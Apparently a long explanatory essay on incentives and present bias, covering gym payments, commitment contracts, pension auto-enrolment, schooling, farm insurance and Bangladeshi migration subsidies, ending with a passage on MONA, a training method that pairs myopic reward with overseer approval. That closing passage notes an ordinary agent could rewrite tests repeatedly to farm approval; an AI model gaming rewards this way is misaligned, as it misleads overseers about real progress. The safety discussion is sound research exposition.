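Attendance among people who had belonged to the gym before the experiment fell back to the control group's level within two months. Among people who had not belonged, it stayed a few percentage points above that level for a full year. Charness and Gneezy also found that payments change the habits only of people who weren't already going, but their lasting effect was much larger. When the offer ended, the workers had to start paying about $13 a fortnight for membership, which might have driven some away. The fee was probably not the main obstacle,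 though, because almost nobody in an earlier pilot responded to an offer of free membership alone.

At the end of the paid month, the researchers offered a random half of the paid employees a commitment contract. These employees could pledge to go no more than 14 days without a gym visit over the next eight weeks, and could stake as much of their own money as they liked. They got the money back if they kept the pledge; otherwise it went to charity. The other half received an almost identical email that encouraged them to set the same goal without staking any money.

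Only 12% of employees took the contract, in line with the low demand for most commitment devices. Yet about 30% of the group offered it used the gym in an average week over those two months, compared with 20% of the control group. The group's attendance was still higher a year later, and *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2015) reports that the difference was detectable several years after the payments ended.

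This is a surprisingly large effect for a contract so few people signed. If the 12% who signed would all otherwise have stopped going, and each made only the minimum of one visit a fortnight, half of them would go in an average week, which adds 6 percentage points. By the third month, the group offered the contract was nearly 10 points ahead of the employees who had received only payments.

The people who signed may have gone more often than they had promised, and thinking about the offer may have encouraged some who turned it down. Chance may also have played a part, because among people new to the gym, those who later received the offer had responded slightly better to the payments before they knew about it. The long-run difference remained significant after Royer and colleagues accounted for this. The contract is therefore a promising way to extend the effect of a payment, though its exact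 contribution is uncertain.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports part of this result. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered commitment contracts in a study of 1,248 people. They found that the contracts significantly increased gym attendance, even though mistaken beliefs and near-random choice influenced who signed them.

The timing of the contract may explain why it worked better than many of the savings and deadline contracts. Employees signed after a month in which they could learn how hard it was to get to the gym. Among those who had gone at least once during that month, 22% signed. The pledge was also lenient enough that employees could take a week's holiday or a business trip without breaking it.

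### Rewards that fade while they are still on offer

Attendance can also fall while an incentive is still in place. Schilbach describes an experiment by Milkman, Minson and Volpp in which some people could listen to gripping audiobooks only at the gym. In the first week, this raised attendance by 0.48 visits, or 51%, compared with a control group. A weaker version of the scheme raised it by 29%. The larger effect shrank by 0.07 visits each week of the nine-week study, although the books were still available. At that rate, it would have disappeared in about seven weeks.

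Part of the effect of any new scheme may be novelty, which wears off whether or not the payments continue. The workers who stopped going after four weeks might not have kept up their doubled attendance for a year even if the company had kept paying. The results in Coimbatore are some evidence against rapid fading, since payments produced large average gains in walking over 12 weeks and some of the extra walking continued afterwards.

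The effects of other health payments have often disappeared after the payments stopped. Charness and Gneezy cite a study by Volpp and colleagues that used a lottery to reward patients for taking their medicine. Patients took it more reliably during the lottery, then returned almost exactly to their earlier behaviour. Charness and Gneezy also report that people paid to quit smoking tended to start again. Offering smokers the Philippine deposit contract had a more lasting effect, which was still present six months after the deposits ended. A month of payments may do less to end an addiction than to get people exercising, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

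### After payments for schoolwork

The three predictions are harder to separate in schools, because researchers there mostly measure test scores. A pupil who has learned fractions still knows them after she stops practising, so her score can stay high without a habit of studying. Her score can also fall even if she studies as much as she did when she was paid, if the new material doesn't build on what she learned then.

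After the Dallas payments for reading books ended, pupils' test scores seemed to return toward their old level. Within a year, the gain among pupils tested in English and the loss among those tested in Spanish had both shrunk, though the estimates are imprecise.

In Houston, the strongest pupils were further ahead in mathematics two years after the payments ended than during the paid year. Later mathematics lessons build on earlier ones, so the knowledge they had already gained could explain this, even if their habits had not changed.

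The weakest Houston pupils come closer to the crowding-out prediction, because they were behind in mathematics a year after the payments stopped, though the gap was no longer significant a year later. If the money had reduced their interest in the subject, the remedy would have been not to pay them. But Fryer and colleagues suggest that these pupils had lost confidence, in which case they needed easier work or better teaching.

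### Who keeps going

The evidence suggests that most people return to their old level of exercise within weeks or months after payments stop. A minority of those who weren't already exercising seem to form a habit, particularly after several required visits. Paying people who already exercise is mostly a waste of money, and the few signs that it harms their motivation come from very small groups.

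Apart from past attendance, it's hard to predict who will keep going. In the Berkeley data, changes in attendance among the paid group fell into two clusters, one around zero and the other around 1 to 1.5 extra visits a week. Only agreeing that fitness is important clearly predicted a large increase. Charness and Gneezy asked the San Diego students whether they wanted to exercise more and whether they thought money would help, and neither answer predicted who changed.

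The people in these experiments may also have been unusually easy to influence. Royer and colleagues enrolled only employees who had answered a survey, about 62% of those invited. When they later offered payments to people who hadn't answered, the response was small. Collins raises a similar concern in *Megastudy scepticism* about a gym megastudy, which compared many programmes on the same population at once. Its participants were gym members who had signed up for a digital programme to build better exercise habits, and earned Amazon points instead of cash. What works for them may not work for someone who has never thought of joining a gym.

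Even so, a payer can save money by offering payments only to people who don't exercise. In Chicago, each of the 40 students in the eight-visit group could earn $125, or $5,000 in total, and 12 of them became regulars, which comes to about $417 per new regular. Excluding the 13 who were already regulars would have lowered that to $281. The saving depends on having attendance records from before anyone knew about the scheme. If the rule were public and permanent, people who wanted the money would have a reason to stay away from the gym until they qualified.

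## Automatic enrolment in pension plans compared with paying people to save

Going to the gym takes effort every time, but saving for a pension can take a single decision, after which the employer deducts the money from every pay packet. Many workers put that decision off for years. An employer can pay them to sign up, or it can make saving the default through automatic enrolment, which means signing them up and letting them opt out.

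Most of the evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the pension accounts that many American employers offer. Workers pay in a share of their salary, choose how to invest it and get a tax break. Employers often add a matching contribution.

### One company's change in 1998

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2001) studied a large health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, workers who wanted to join the company's plan had to fill in a form or telephone, choose a contribution of 1% to 15% of pay, and divide it among nine funds. The company then began enrolling every new worker at 3% of pay unless the worker refused, and put the money in a money market fund, which is safe but earns little. Workers could still change their contribution or leave at any time, and after a year's service the company still added 50 cents per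 dollar on the first 6% of pay they contributed.

The next table compares workers hired in the years before and after the change, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. The last row is the share of workers contributing multiplied by their average contribution.

| | Hired before the change | Hired after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers contributing | 37% | 86% |
| Share in the pay group least likely to contribute | 13% | 80% |
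| Share in the pay group most likely to contribute | 68% | 95% |
| Average contribution of those who contributed | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Average contribution of all workers | 2.7% of pay | 3.8% of pay |

The number of savers more than doubled, but the average amount saved rose by only about 1% of pay because most new savers stayed at 3%. Among workers hired after the change, 61% kept both the 3% contribution and the money market fund. Only 1% of workers hired earlier chose that combination.

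The default also seems to have lowered some people's saving. If it had affected only people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new workers would have contributed 3%. In fact, 65% did, so roughly 12% of workers would probably have chosen some other rate without the default, in most cases a higher one.

Workers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the groups were similar in most respects. The company also stopped making new workers wait a year before joining the plan. Madrian and Shea checked whether this mattered by comparing two earlier groups, one of which had been able to join sooner. After 15 to 27 months, 49% of each group was contributing.

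### Why people stay at the default

One explanation is procrastination. Suppose that choosing a contribution and a fund feels like losing 10 to a worker on the day she does it, and that each month of delay reduces her later benefits by 3. She is naive, with a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 1. Waiting a month feels like losing only 0.6 × (10 + 3) = 7.8, so she waits, expecting to sign up next month, and then faces the same choice again. After a year, she has lost 36 in later benefits by putting off a task that would have felt like losing 10.

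In this example, she waits if beta is below 0.77, however much the pension is worth in total. Even mild present bias can therefore make people postpone a very good investment indefinitely if they lose little by each delay. A bonus of slightly more than 2.2, available only today, would get her to sign up. Automatic enrolment removes the need to sign up, but raising her contribution from 3% is another unpleasant task that she loses little by delaying, so she is likely to put that off too.

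Several findings fit this explanation. Among workers whom the company had not enrolled automatically, participation rose steadily with years of service. Nearly everyone who refused automatic enrolment did so in the first month. If those who stayed had wanted to leave but not got round to it, more of them would have left later. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review their own research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, including a survey at another large employer where 68% of workers felt they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

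Another company had required every worker to choose a contribution, which could be nothing, by a deadline. Three months after joining, workers under this rule were 28 percentage points more likely to be saving than workers who could put off the choice. Workers without the deadline took two and a half years to reach the same level. The deadline applied to one short task, whereas the weekly targets in the library experiment required people to keep up a pace.

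The effort of deciding also matters. At two large employers, Beshears and colleagues gave workers who weren't saving a form that let them tick a box to accept a contribution and investment the employer had already picked. Within three months, the form raised participation among these workers by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Workers may also treat the default as advice. Some people hired before April 1998 waited until after the change to join the plan that Madrian and Shea studied. They had to choose a fund, so inertia could not have put them in the default money market fund. They were still much more likely to choose it than colleagues who had joined before the change, perhaps because they thought the company recommended it, though late joiners may also have been more cautious investors.

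However, defaults can work without present bias. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Taha Choukhmane in which joining, leaving or changing a contribution is as much trouble to a worker as losing $250. New workers often leave before they earn the right to keep their employer's matching money, so they lose little by waiting to join. They also lose little by staying in a plan that enrolled them. In this model, automatic enrolment raises saving over a working life only slightly, because people who start late catch up.

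### How much of the saving lasts

Choi and colleagues then measured how much automatic enrolment adds to retirement savings once people have changed jobs and withdrawn money. Three of the five researchers had helped produce the earlier, larger estimates. The study covered nine American companies that introduced automatic policies between 2003 and 2011, and compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

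Four of the companies introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two others already had automatic enrolment and added automatic escalation, which raises a worker's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the worker opts out. The remaining three introduced both at once.

To compare workers who stayed for different lengths of time, the researchers converted the savings each worker had when they left the company into the constant contribution that would have produced them. The table shows the estimated increase in saving, as a percentage of pay, after each correction.

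| Calculation | Enrolment alone | Escalation added to enrolment | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the first year forward, assuming 85% accept escalation | | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Use the share who accepted the first increase | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Use five years of contributions | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Subtract employer money that workers forfeited | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Subtract withdrawals | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

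The 85% came from an earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler, whose data mostly showed only whether workers had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues found that, in a sample of 21 plans, only 43% of workers received the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

Using five years of data shrinks the estimates further because workers who had to enrol themselves gradually caught up. Most of the increases under escalation would have happened without it.

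Workers who leave early lose some of the employer's contributions. At four of the companies, they kept none of these contributions unless they stayed more than three years. Between 43% and 90% of new workers left within five years, depending on the company and the year they were hired.

Withdrawals make the largest difference in the enrolment-only companies. On average, workers who left took out 42% of their savings as cash. For accounts holding less than $1,000, the figure was over 90%, because an employer could close such an account and send the worker a cheque without asking. For accounts of $20,000 or more, it was 11% to 16%. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the workers it covered cashed out a larger share of their savings than other workers did.

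Averaged over all nine companies, the estimated gain falls from 2.6% of pay to 0.6%. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024) summarizes an August 2024 draft that put the gain from escalation at 0.3%, but the December version in the table puts it at 0.2%. The correction is consistent with the 1998 finding that far more people join a plan when their company enrols them, but it shows that counting new savers greatly overstates how much more money they will have when they retire.

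A gain of 0.6% of pay still matters, because it is about a fifth of what workers at the four enrolment-only companies saved without the policy, and a company can achieve it with little extra administration. Results ranged from 0.1% at one of the four to 1.4% at another, so nine companies are too few to give a precise national average.

The calculation assumes that people repeat their behaviour in every later job. The new workers' average age was about 30 to 38, and older workers may change jobs less often, which would make the lasting effect larger. Acceptance of escalation may also be higher elsewhere. In plans run by Vanguard, an investment company, about 63% accepted the first increase. With Vanguard's rates, Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.9% from adding escalation and 1.1% from introducing both policies. These figures are probably too high, because they assume none of the extra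 people accepting escalation would have raised their contributions anyway.

Other assumptions make the original estimates too generous. One is that any money a worker moves to another retirement account stays saved until retirement. Some withdrawals may also be sensible, since a person who has just lost a job may need the money more now than at 70.

### Matching contributions and tax subsidies

Employers who match pension contributions are paying workers to save. *The Impact of Employer Matching on Savings Plan Participation Under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2007) estimates that, at companies with automatic enrolment, removing a typical match of 50% on the first 6% of pay would lower participation by 5 to 11 percentage points six months after workers become eligible. At one company that ended its match, participation fell by 8 points. By comparison, automatic enrolment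 raised participation by 49 points at the company Madrian and Shea studied.

These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A worker whose company stops matching has to act to leave the plan, so inertia also hides some of the effect of the match. The evidence is mixed on whether a match persuades people to join. Madrian and Shea cite a study by Leslie Papke in which companies with a 50% match had participation about 10 percentage points higher than companies without one, but the gap disappeared once she accounted for other lasting differences between the companies. Another study found a strong effect.

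Raising an existing match may not do much either. In *Improving 401(k) Matches Using Hypothetical Choices*, Carranza, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they would save under different matching formulas. They found that the answers accurately predicted contributions in real plans and that contributions hardly responded to the match rate. American employers distribute about $250 billion a year through matching formulas.

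Governments also pay people to save, usually by taxing pension savings less than other savings. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, used 41 million observations covering the population of Denmark to test how well this works. Each dollar the government spent on subsidies raised total saving by about one cent. An earlier version of the paper (2012) estimated that 85% of people were passive savers who did not respond to subsidies, and that the other 15% responded mainly by moving money they had already saved.

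For example, suppose a woman has 100,000 kroner in an ordinary account and moves 10,000 into a subsidized pension account. She collects the subsidy, but her total savings haven't increased, just as some people in Coimbatore earned money without walking any further. This shift looks like new saving in data on pension accounts alone, but the Danish data also covered people's other savings.

Automatic contributions raised total saving much more than paying people to save did, because they reached passive savers. According to Choi and colleagues' account of the Danish study, when employers or the government had to pay more into people's pensions, people offset only about 30% of the increase by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. Total saving therefore rose by about 70 cents for each extra dollar contributed.

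The 70 cents and the one cent are returns on different kinds of spending, because taxpayers fund subsidies, while automatic contributions come mostly from workers' pay or their employers. The Danish contributions were also compulsory, whereas workers can opt out of automatic enrolment. The comparison still shows a serious weakness of paying people to save. Those who respond tend to be richer and better informed, while those least prepared for retirement tend not to.

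### Borrowing while saving

People can also offset automatic saving by borrowing. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the government required employers to enrol their workers automatically and randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 workers. This let Beshears and colleagues compare similar people who had started at different times. In their 2024 review, they report that over the first three and a half years, each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as credit card debt. New borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new saving.

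That may understate the cost to some workers, because credit card interest is often higher than the return on a pension. But workers' credit scores rose slightly and they defaulted on fewer loans. They also became 0.6 percentage points more likely each year to have a mortgage. A mortgage adds to their debt but gives them a home, so the effect on their wealth is unclear.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found little sign of extra debt among the US Army's civilian employees. The army had enrolled them at 3% of pay, and after four years they had contributed an extra 4.1% of a year's salary. But that study was much smaller, and its margin of error included the British result.

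### Choosing the default

How well a default works depends on the judgement of whoever sets it. At another company in Beshears and colleagues' review, about as many workers saved when they were automatically enrolled at 6% of pay as at 3%. After 15 to 24 months, 49% of workers with the 6% default were contributing 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full match, compared with 24% of workers with the 3% default.

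Madrian and Shea simulated what a low default could do over 20 years. From the fourth year, average savings were lower with automatic enrolment than under the old rules, because many people stayed at the default 3% contribution and in the default money market fund. Low savers still did better with automatic enrolment for most of the 20 years. The simulation was a worst case because it assumed that nobody would ever change their contribution or investments. In fact, the share of automatically enrolled savers who kept the full default fell from 92% to 57% over their first 15 months.

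A single default suits a workforce less well when people's needs differ widely. In that case, requiring everyone to choose by a deadline may work better, because it counters procrastination without steering people to the same contribution rate.

Britain raised its minimum total pension contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of pay without a significant increase in opting out. Inertia may not be the only reason, because the employer contribution that workers would lose by leaving also rose, from 1% to 2% and then 3%. Payments may therefore make automatic enrolment more effective by giving people a reason to stay.

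A default also depends on people continuing to do nothing. They don't have to sign up for it, as they did for the locked accounts in the Philippines, but an event such as a job change can end its effect. A worker who changes jobs can withdraw her savings, and a new employer with automatic escalation will start her again at its lowest rate. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias first keeps people in the plan and then leads them to spend the money once they can withdraw it.

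One proposal is to carry a worker's contribution rate over to her next job, or to tie it to her age rather than her years with one employer. Governments could also make retirement savings harder to withdraw early. That would leave more money for retirement, but it could hurt people who lose a job and need the money, unless they also had emergency savings.

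## Schooling, farming and migration choices held back by missing money or information

Present bias is only one possible reason for low investment. A worker who pays nothing into a pension may be putting it off, but she may also have nothing to spare, or be right that she needs the money now.

Suppose an investment costs 100 today and usually returns 150 next year. Someone with a beta of 0.6 turns it down because the return feels like only 90. Four people without present bias might refuse it too. The first has only 40 and can't borrow the rest. The second thinks it returns 95. The third would go hungry if it failed. The fourth has poor soil and would get back only 90, so refusing is the right choice.

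The corrective payment of 60 for a beta of 0.6 would probably persuade all five, including the farmer with poor soil. So a payment that raises investment doesn't show that present bias was the problem, or that the extra investment was worthwhile.

### What Dominican boys expected to earn

In the Dominican Republic, school was compulsory only until eighth grade (about age 14), and only 25% to 30% of young people finished secondary school. In a 2001 household survey, Jensen (2010, *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*) found that men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned 4,479 pesos a month (about $270), 41% more than those who had stopped after primary school.

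Jensen asked 2,250 eighth-grade boys what they expected to earn at that age. On average, they expected 3,516 pesos if they left school immediately and 3,845 if they finished secondary school, a gain of 9%. About 42% expected no gain at all. If the boys were right, even someone who discounted the future at only 5% a year would have been better off leaving.

Over 70% of the boys said they learned about earnings mainly from people in their community. This could mislead boys in poor neighbourhoods if educated people who find good jobs move away. Jensen found some support for this explanation but couldn't rule out others.

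At a random half of the schools, the interviewer finished by reading out the average earnings at each level of education. Four to six months later, the boys who had heard the figures estimated the gain from secondary school at 765 pesos a month, compared with 418 among the other boys. Over four years, they completed 0.20 more years of schooling than the other boys (standard error 0.08). This effect came almost entirely from the better-off half of the boys, as the next table shows (standard errors in brackets).

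| | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the expected monthly gain from secondary school, in pesos | 344 (41) | 386 (41) |
| Rise in the share returning to school the next year, in percentage points | 0.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (3.8) |
| Rise in the share finishing secondary school, in percentage points | −1.0 (2.6) | 5.4 (3.1) |
| Extra years of schooling | 0.04 (0.11) | 0.33 (0.12) |

The poorer boys raised their expectations about as much as the others but didn't stay in school longer. Their families may have been unable to pay for school or to do without the boys' wages. But the poorer boys started with lower expectations, so the same increase may have left more of them unconvinced. Jensen didn't design the experiment to compare income groups, and the difference between them was statistically significant only for years of schooling.

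Reading out the information cost little, but the gain in schooling per dollar was not especially large. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education* estimates that the information added 0.23 years of schooling per $100, or about $435 for each extra year. Which information is useful also varies from place to place. People surveyed in Berry and Coffman (2012) judged the link between schooling and wages quite accurately but greatly underestimated the chance of finding work, especially for the highly educated.

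### How many students lack the money for college

If a lack of credit keeps young people out of education, their beliefs about its returns should affect their schooling less when their families are poor. Jensen cites research by Attanasio and Kaufmann that found this pattern in Mexico, where expected returns predicted schooling only among the less poor.

Economists disagree about how often a lack of credit limits schooling in the United States. Students from richer families are more likely to go to college, but they also tend to do better at school. In *The Evidence on Credit Constraints in Post-Secondary Schooling*, Carneiro and Heckman (2002) compared young people with similar test scores and family backgrounds. They estimated that a lack of credit affected at most 8% of them, and attributed most of the gap in college attendance between rich and poor to advantages that build up throughout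 childhood.

Belley and Lochner (2007), in *The Changing Role of Family Income and Ability in Determining Educational Achievement*, found that family income mattered much more for students who reached college age in the early 2000s than for those who did so in the early 1980s, even among students with similar scores. This could mean that credit limits now affect more students, but richer parents might also be more willing to pay for college, so the income gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

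A loan that only some students can get is a better test. In Chile, students qualified for certain college loans if they scored above a cutoff on the admissions test. Solis (2017), in *Credit Access and College Enrollment*, found that students just above the cutoff were about twice as likely to enrol immediately as those just below it. This is strong evidence that credit mattered for those students, but weaker evidence about the United States, where government loans are widely available.

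### Cash and rainfall insurance in northern Ghana

Farmers in northern Ghana depend on rain, and the median farmer used no fertilizer or other chemicals. When asked why they didn't invest more, farmers most often blamed a lack of money, though they also mentioned unpredictable rain. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) tested both explanations by giving some maize farmers cash and others insurance.

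The two explanations predict opposite responses to insurance. A farmer who needs credit would invest more if she received cash, but slightly less if she received insurance. Insurance promises her money after a bad season but none now, and because she expects to be better off later, she would want to spend more on food today. A farmer who has enough money but fears a drought would invest much more if she were insured and only a little more if she received cash.

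In the first year, the researchers randomly divided 502 households into four groups, which received cash, free insurance, both or neither. The cash averaged $420. The insurance paid out according to the number of dry or wet days at a nearby rain gauge, so farmers couldn't collect by neglecting their fields. In the second year, the researchers gave cash to a new group and sold insurance at randomly chosen prices. The table combines both years, with standard errors in brackets.

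| | Average without cash or insurance | Effect of insurance alone | Effect of cash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acres farmed | 5.9 | 1.0 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.5) |
| Spending on fertilizer and other chemicals | $158 | $38 (15) | $56 (17) |
| Total cost, including family labour | $2,058 | $266 (134) | $2 (149) |
| Value of the harvest | $1,177 | $104 (81) | $65 (90) |

Insured farmers found the money to farm more land, which suggests that risk was a bigger obstacle than a lack of cash. They decided how much land to farm before the insurance could pay anything, so they weren't spending payouts. Cash still raised spending on chemicals, so money may have mattered for some purchases.

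It's less clear that the farmers had been underinvesting. Insurance raised costs by more than it raised the value of the harvest, although both estimates are imprecise. The result depends heavily on the value of family labour, which the researchers priced at local wages though family members might have struggled to find paid work. The comparison also covers only two seasons of weather. Insured farmers shifted towards maize, which is sensitive to rainfall, and the estimated effect on their harvests ranged from a loss of $127 in the driest conditions to a gain of $344 in the wettest.

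Insurance probably made households better off in any case. The share reporting missed meals fell by 8 percentage points, from 23%. Yet only 40% to 50% of farmers bought insurance at a price equal to its average payout. They were more likely to buy it after they or people they knew had received a payout, and less likely after a good season in which their own policy had paid nothing. So some farmers who need insurance may turn it down because they don't trust it.

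### Telling the explanations apart

Different offers can help identify what is holding people back. The next table shows whether each offer should raise investment under each explanation, taken alone.

| Offer | Present bias | Lack of credit | Lack of insurance | Returns underestimated | Investment doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information about returns | No | No | No | Yes | No |
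| Loan | Yes, because it postpones the cost | Yes | Only if the borrower needn't repay after a failure | No | No |
| Insurance | No | No, and it may fall | Yes | No | No |
| Small price cut | Yes, if it ends a delay | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Offer made when people have money | Yes | Yes, if saving is hard | No | No | No |
| Commitment device | Yes, for people who know their bias | No | No | No | No |

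Offering people a loan doesn't show whether present bias or a lack of credit kept them from investing. Changing the timing of an offer doesn't either, so the success of selling fertilizer to Kenyan farmers just after the harvest fits both explanations. Offering a commitment device is a better test, though people who are unaware of their present bias may refuse it. A small price cut is also a weak test, because it can persuade anyone who was already close to investing, whatever made them hesitate.

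People may also face several obstacles at once. The poorer Dominican boys seem to have both underestimated the returns to schooling and lacked money. Telling them about the returns didn't keep them in school, but that doesn't show their beliefs were accurate. A loan without that information might also have failed.

### A bus fare in Bangladesh

In Rangpur, a region of northern Bangladesh, work is scarce and food is expensive in the months before the main rice harvest. Families often go hungry, although some could send a member to work in a city. In 2008, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak tested ways to encourage this seasonal migration among 1,900 poor households in 100 villages (*Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, 2014).

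The researchers offered households in some villages 600 taka (about $8.50), enough for the return bus fare, if someone migrated. They offered households in other villages the same amount as an interest-free loan. Both groups could get another 200 taka if the migrant reported to the researchers at the destination. A third set of villages received only information about jobs and wages, and a control group received nothing.

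| Offer | Households sending a migrant in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Cash | 59.0% |
| Loan | 56.8% |
| Information only | 35.9% |
| Nothing | 36.0% |

Families who sent a migrant because of the offer consumed 30% to 35% more per person than they otherwise would have. Bryan and colleagues estimate that such a family gained about 2,840 taka in consumption over two months, for travel costs of 1,038 taka. Present bias alone would have kept these families at home only if their beta were below about 0.37, far lower than most estimates. But this calculation leaves out the unpleasantness of living apart, which could be considerable.

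A year later, with no further payment, households in the villages that had received cash or loans were still 9 percentage points more likely to send a migrant, and in 2011 the gap was 7 points. The effect may have lasted because migrants learned that they could find work, or formed a connection with an employer, such as a rickshaw owner who trusted them with his vehicle. Kenyan farmers, by contrast, went back to their old habits after the fertilizer offer ended.

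Bryan and colleagues suggest that many families had never tried migrating because they couldn't afford for it to fail. In their model, losses become much more painful as a family's spending, *c*, approaches the minimum it needs to survive, *s*. A simple version is

$$u(c) = -\frac{1000}{c-s}$$

Suppose a family has 1,000 taka more than it needs to survive, and the bus fare is 600. A member who migrates has a 70% chance of finding work, which would leave the family 1,500 taka better off after the fare. Otherwise the family loses the 600.

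| | Money above subsistence if he finds work | Money above subsistence if he doesn't | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1.00 |
| He goes and pays the fare | 2,500 | 400 | −1.03 |
| He goes with a loan that he repays only if he finds work | 2,500 | 1,000 | −0.58 |

Going would bring an average gain of 870 taka, but the family narrowly prefers that he stay. A family with 3,000 taka above subsistence would send him without help, because it values going at −0.28 and staying at −0.33. The loan makes the trip worthwhile for the poorer family because it also works as insurance. The real loans worked the same way, because everyone understood that the lender wouldn't press a very poor family to repay. About 80% of borrowers repaid.

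This explanation fits much of the evidence. The poorest households responded most to the offers. In 2011, loans conditional on migrating had a larger effect than unconditional loans, so a lack of cash doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle. An offer of insurance led as many households to migrate as the other incentives did.

But a family could have saved 600 taka in a good year and tried migrating once. When Bryan and colleagues let the families in their model save, nearly all of them soon saved up and tried it. The model could reproduce the families' actual behaviour only if they were implausibly afraid of risk. The researchers suggest that families may have lacked a good way to save, held mistaken beliefs, or not been fully rational, but they didn't have the data to tell which.

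Present bias could still be part of the explanation. A family that would migrate if it had the fare might keep putting off saving for it, as workers put off joining a pension plan. The information treatment doesn't rule out mistaken beliefs either, since people may not have believed what they heard or may have doubted that average wages applied to them. Offering families a locked savings account after the harvest would help separate these explanations. If many used it to save for the fare and then migrated, difficulty saving would look more important than fear of a failed trip.

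### When the payments reached more villages

Evidence Action, an American charity, expanded the loans under the name No Lean Season, reaching almost 700 villages in 2017. A randomized trial that year found no increase in migration, income or consumption. The International Growth Centre, a research organization, reports problems with implementation and lower take-up than expected. Two of the four migration subsidy trials reviewed in *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found a significant increase in migration.

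The larger programme may also have reached people who needed it less. In 2008, a household qualified only if it owned little land and someone had recently missed meals, which was true of 56% of households. According to GiveWell, a household could qualify in 2017 by meeting either condition, and about 77% did. If the offer works mainly for families close to subsistence, looser rules would weaken its average effect. But they alone wouldn't explain why the effect disappeared, because the poorest families still qualified.

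Evidence Action later ended the programme, concluding that rebuilding it would take too many resources from its other work. It said it was not claiming that migration subsidies don't work. Without knowing why the 2008 offer succeeded, it's hard to tell whether the later programme was badly run or reached the wrong families, or whether conditions were different in the cities where migrants looked for work.

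## An AI trained on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval

Researchers who study farmers in Ghana or families in Bangladesh have to infer from indirect evidence why people don't invest. With a horizon-one agent, the reason is clear from the start, because its training ignores all later rewards.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed making up for this with approval rewards, a method they call MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

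### The two training rules

An ordinary agent learns to maximize the expected total of present and future rewards:

$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a) + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the current state, and the later *r* terms are the rewards for later actions, discounted by gamma. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds one new term, the approval reward *A*:

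$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; \left[r(s_t,a) + A(s_t,a)\right]$$

The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a rule written by hand. The overseer can be slow and expensive, because training can wait for its estimate.

### How much foresight the overseer has to supply

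The value of a state, *V*\*(*s*), is the highest total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. The Bellman equation, a basic result in reinforcement learning, breaks this value into the reward for the next action and the value of the state *s′* that follows:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]\right)$$

The best action in any state maximizes the expression in brackets. If the overseer sets the approval equal to γE[*V*\*(*s′*)], a MONA agent maximizes the same expression. It therefore chooses the best action in every state without looking ahead, as Farquhar and colleagues prove. The overseer has done all the looking ahead, to the end of the task. This approval is the corrective payment for someone with a beta of 0, which equals the whole later benefit.

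Suppose an agent can write tests for a reward of -1, then write the program for a reward of -2, and then deliver it for a reward of 10. It can stop at any point for a reward of 0, and gamma is 1.

| Action | Immediate reward | Ideal approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the tests | −1 | 8 | 7 |
| Write the program | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| Deliver the program | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without approval, the agent stops immediately, because writing tests gives a reward of −1 and stopping gives 0. To set the approval of 8, the overseer has to estimate the negative reward for writing the program and the value of the finished program. The overseer also has to assume that the agent will write the program, which it will do only if the overseer approves of that action too. These estimates don't need to be exact, since the agent will continue with any approval above 1 for the tests and above 2 for the program.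 Precision matters more when the agent is choosing between several good options.

Few overseers could work out the ideal approval for a complicated task, but Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent does at least as well as an imperfect expert if the approval equals the reward that the expert would go on to earn from the next state. The agent can always take the expert's action, so it takes a different one only when it expects to gain more. A MONA agent can therefore outperform an expert whom it could only match by imitation.

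### Approval and reward shaping

The approvals in the table add up to 18, although the whole task is worth 7. This is harmless with a horizon-one agent, which never adds them up, but an ordinary agent adds them up. If it could rewrite the tests as often as it liked, it would collect another 8 each time.

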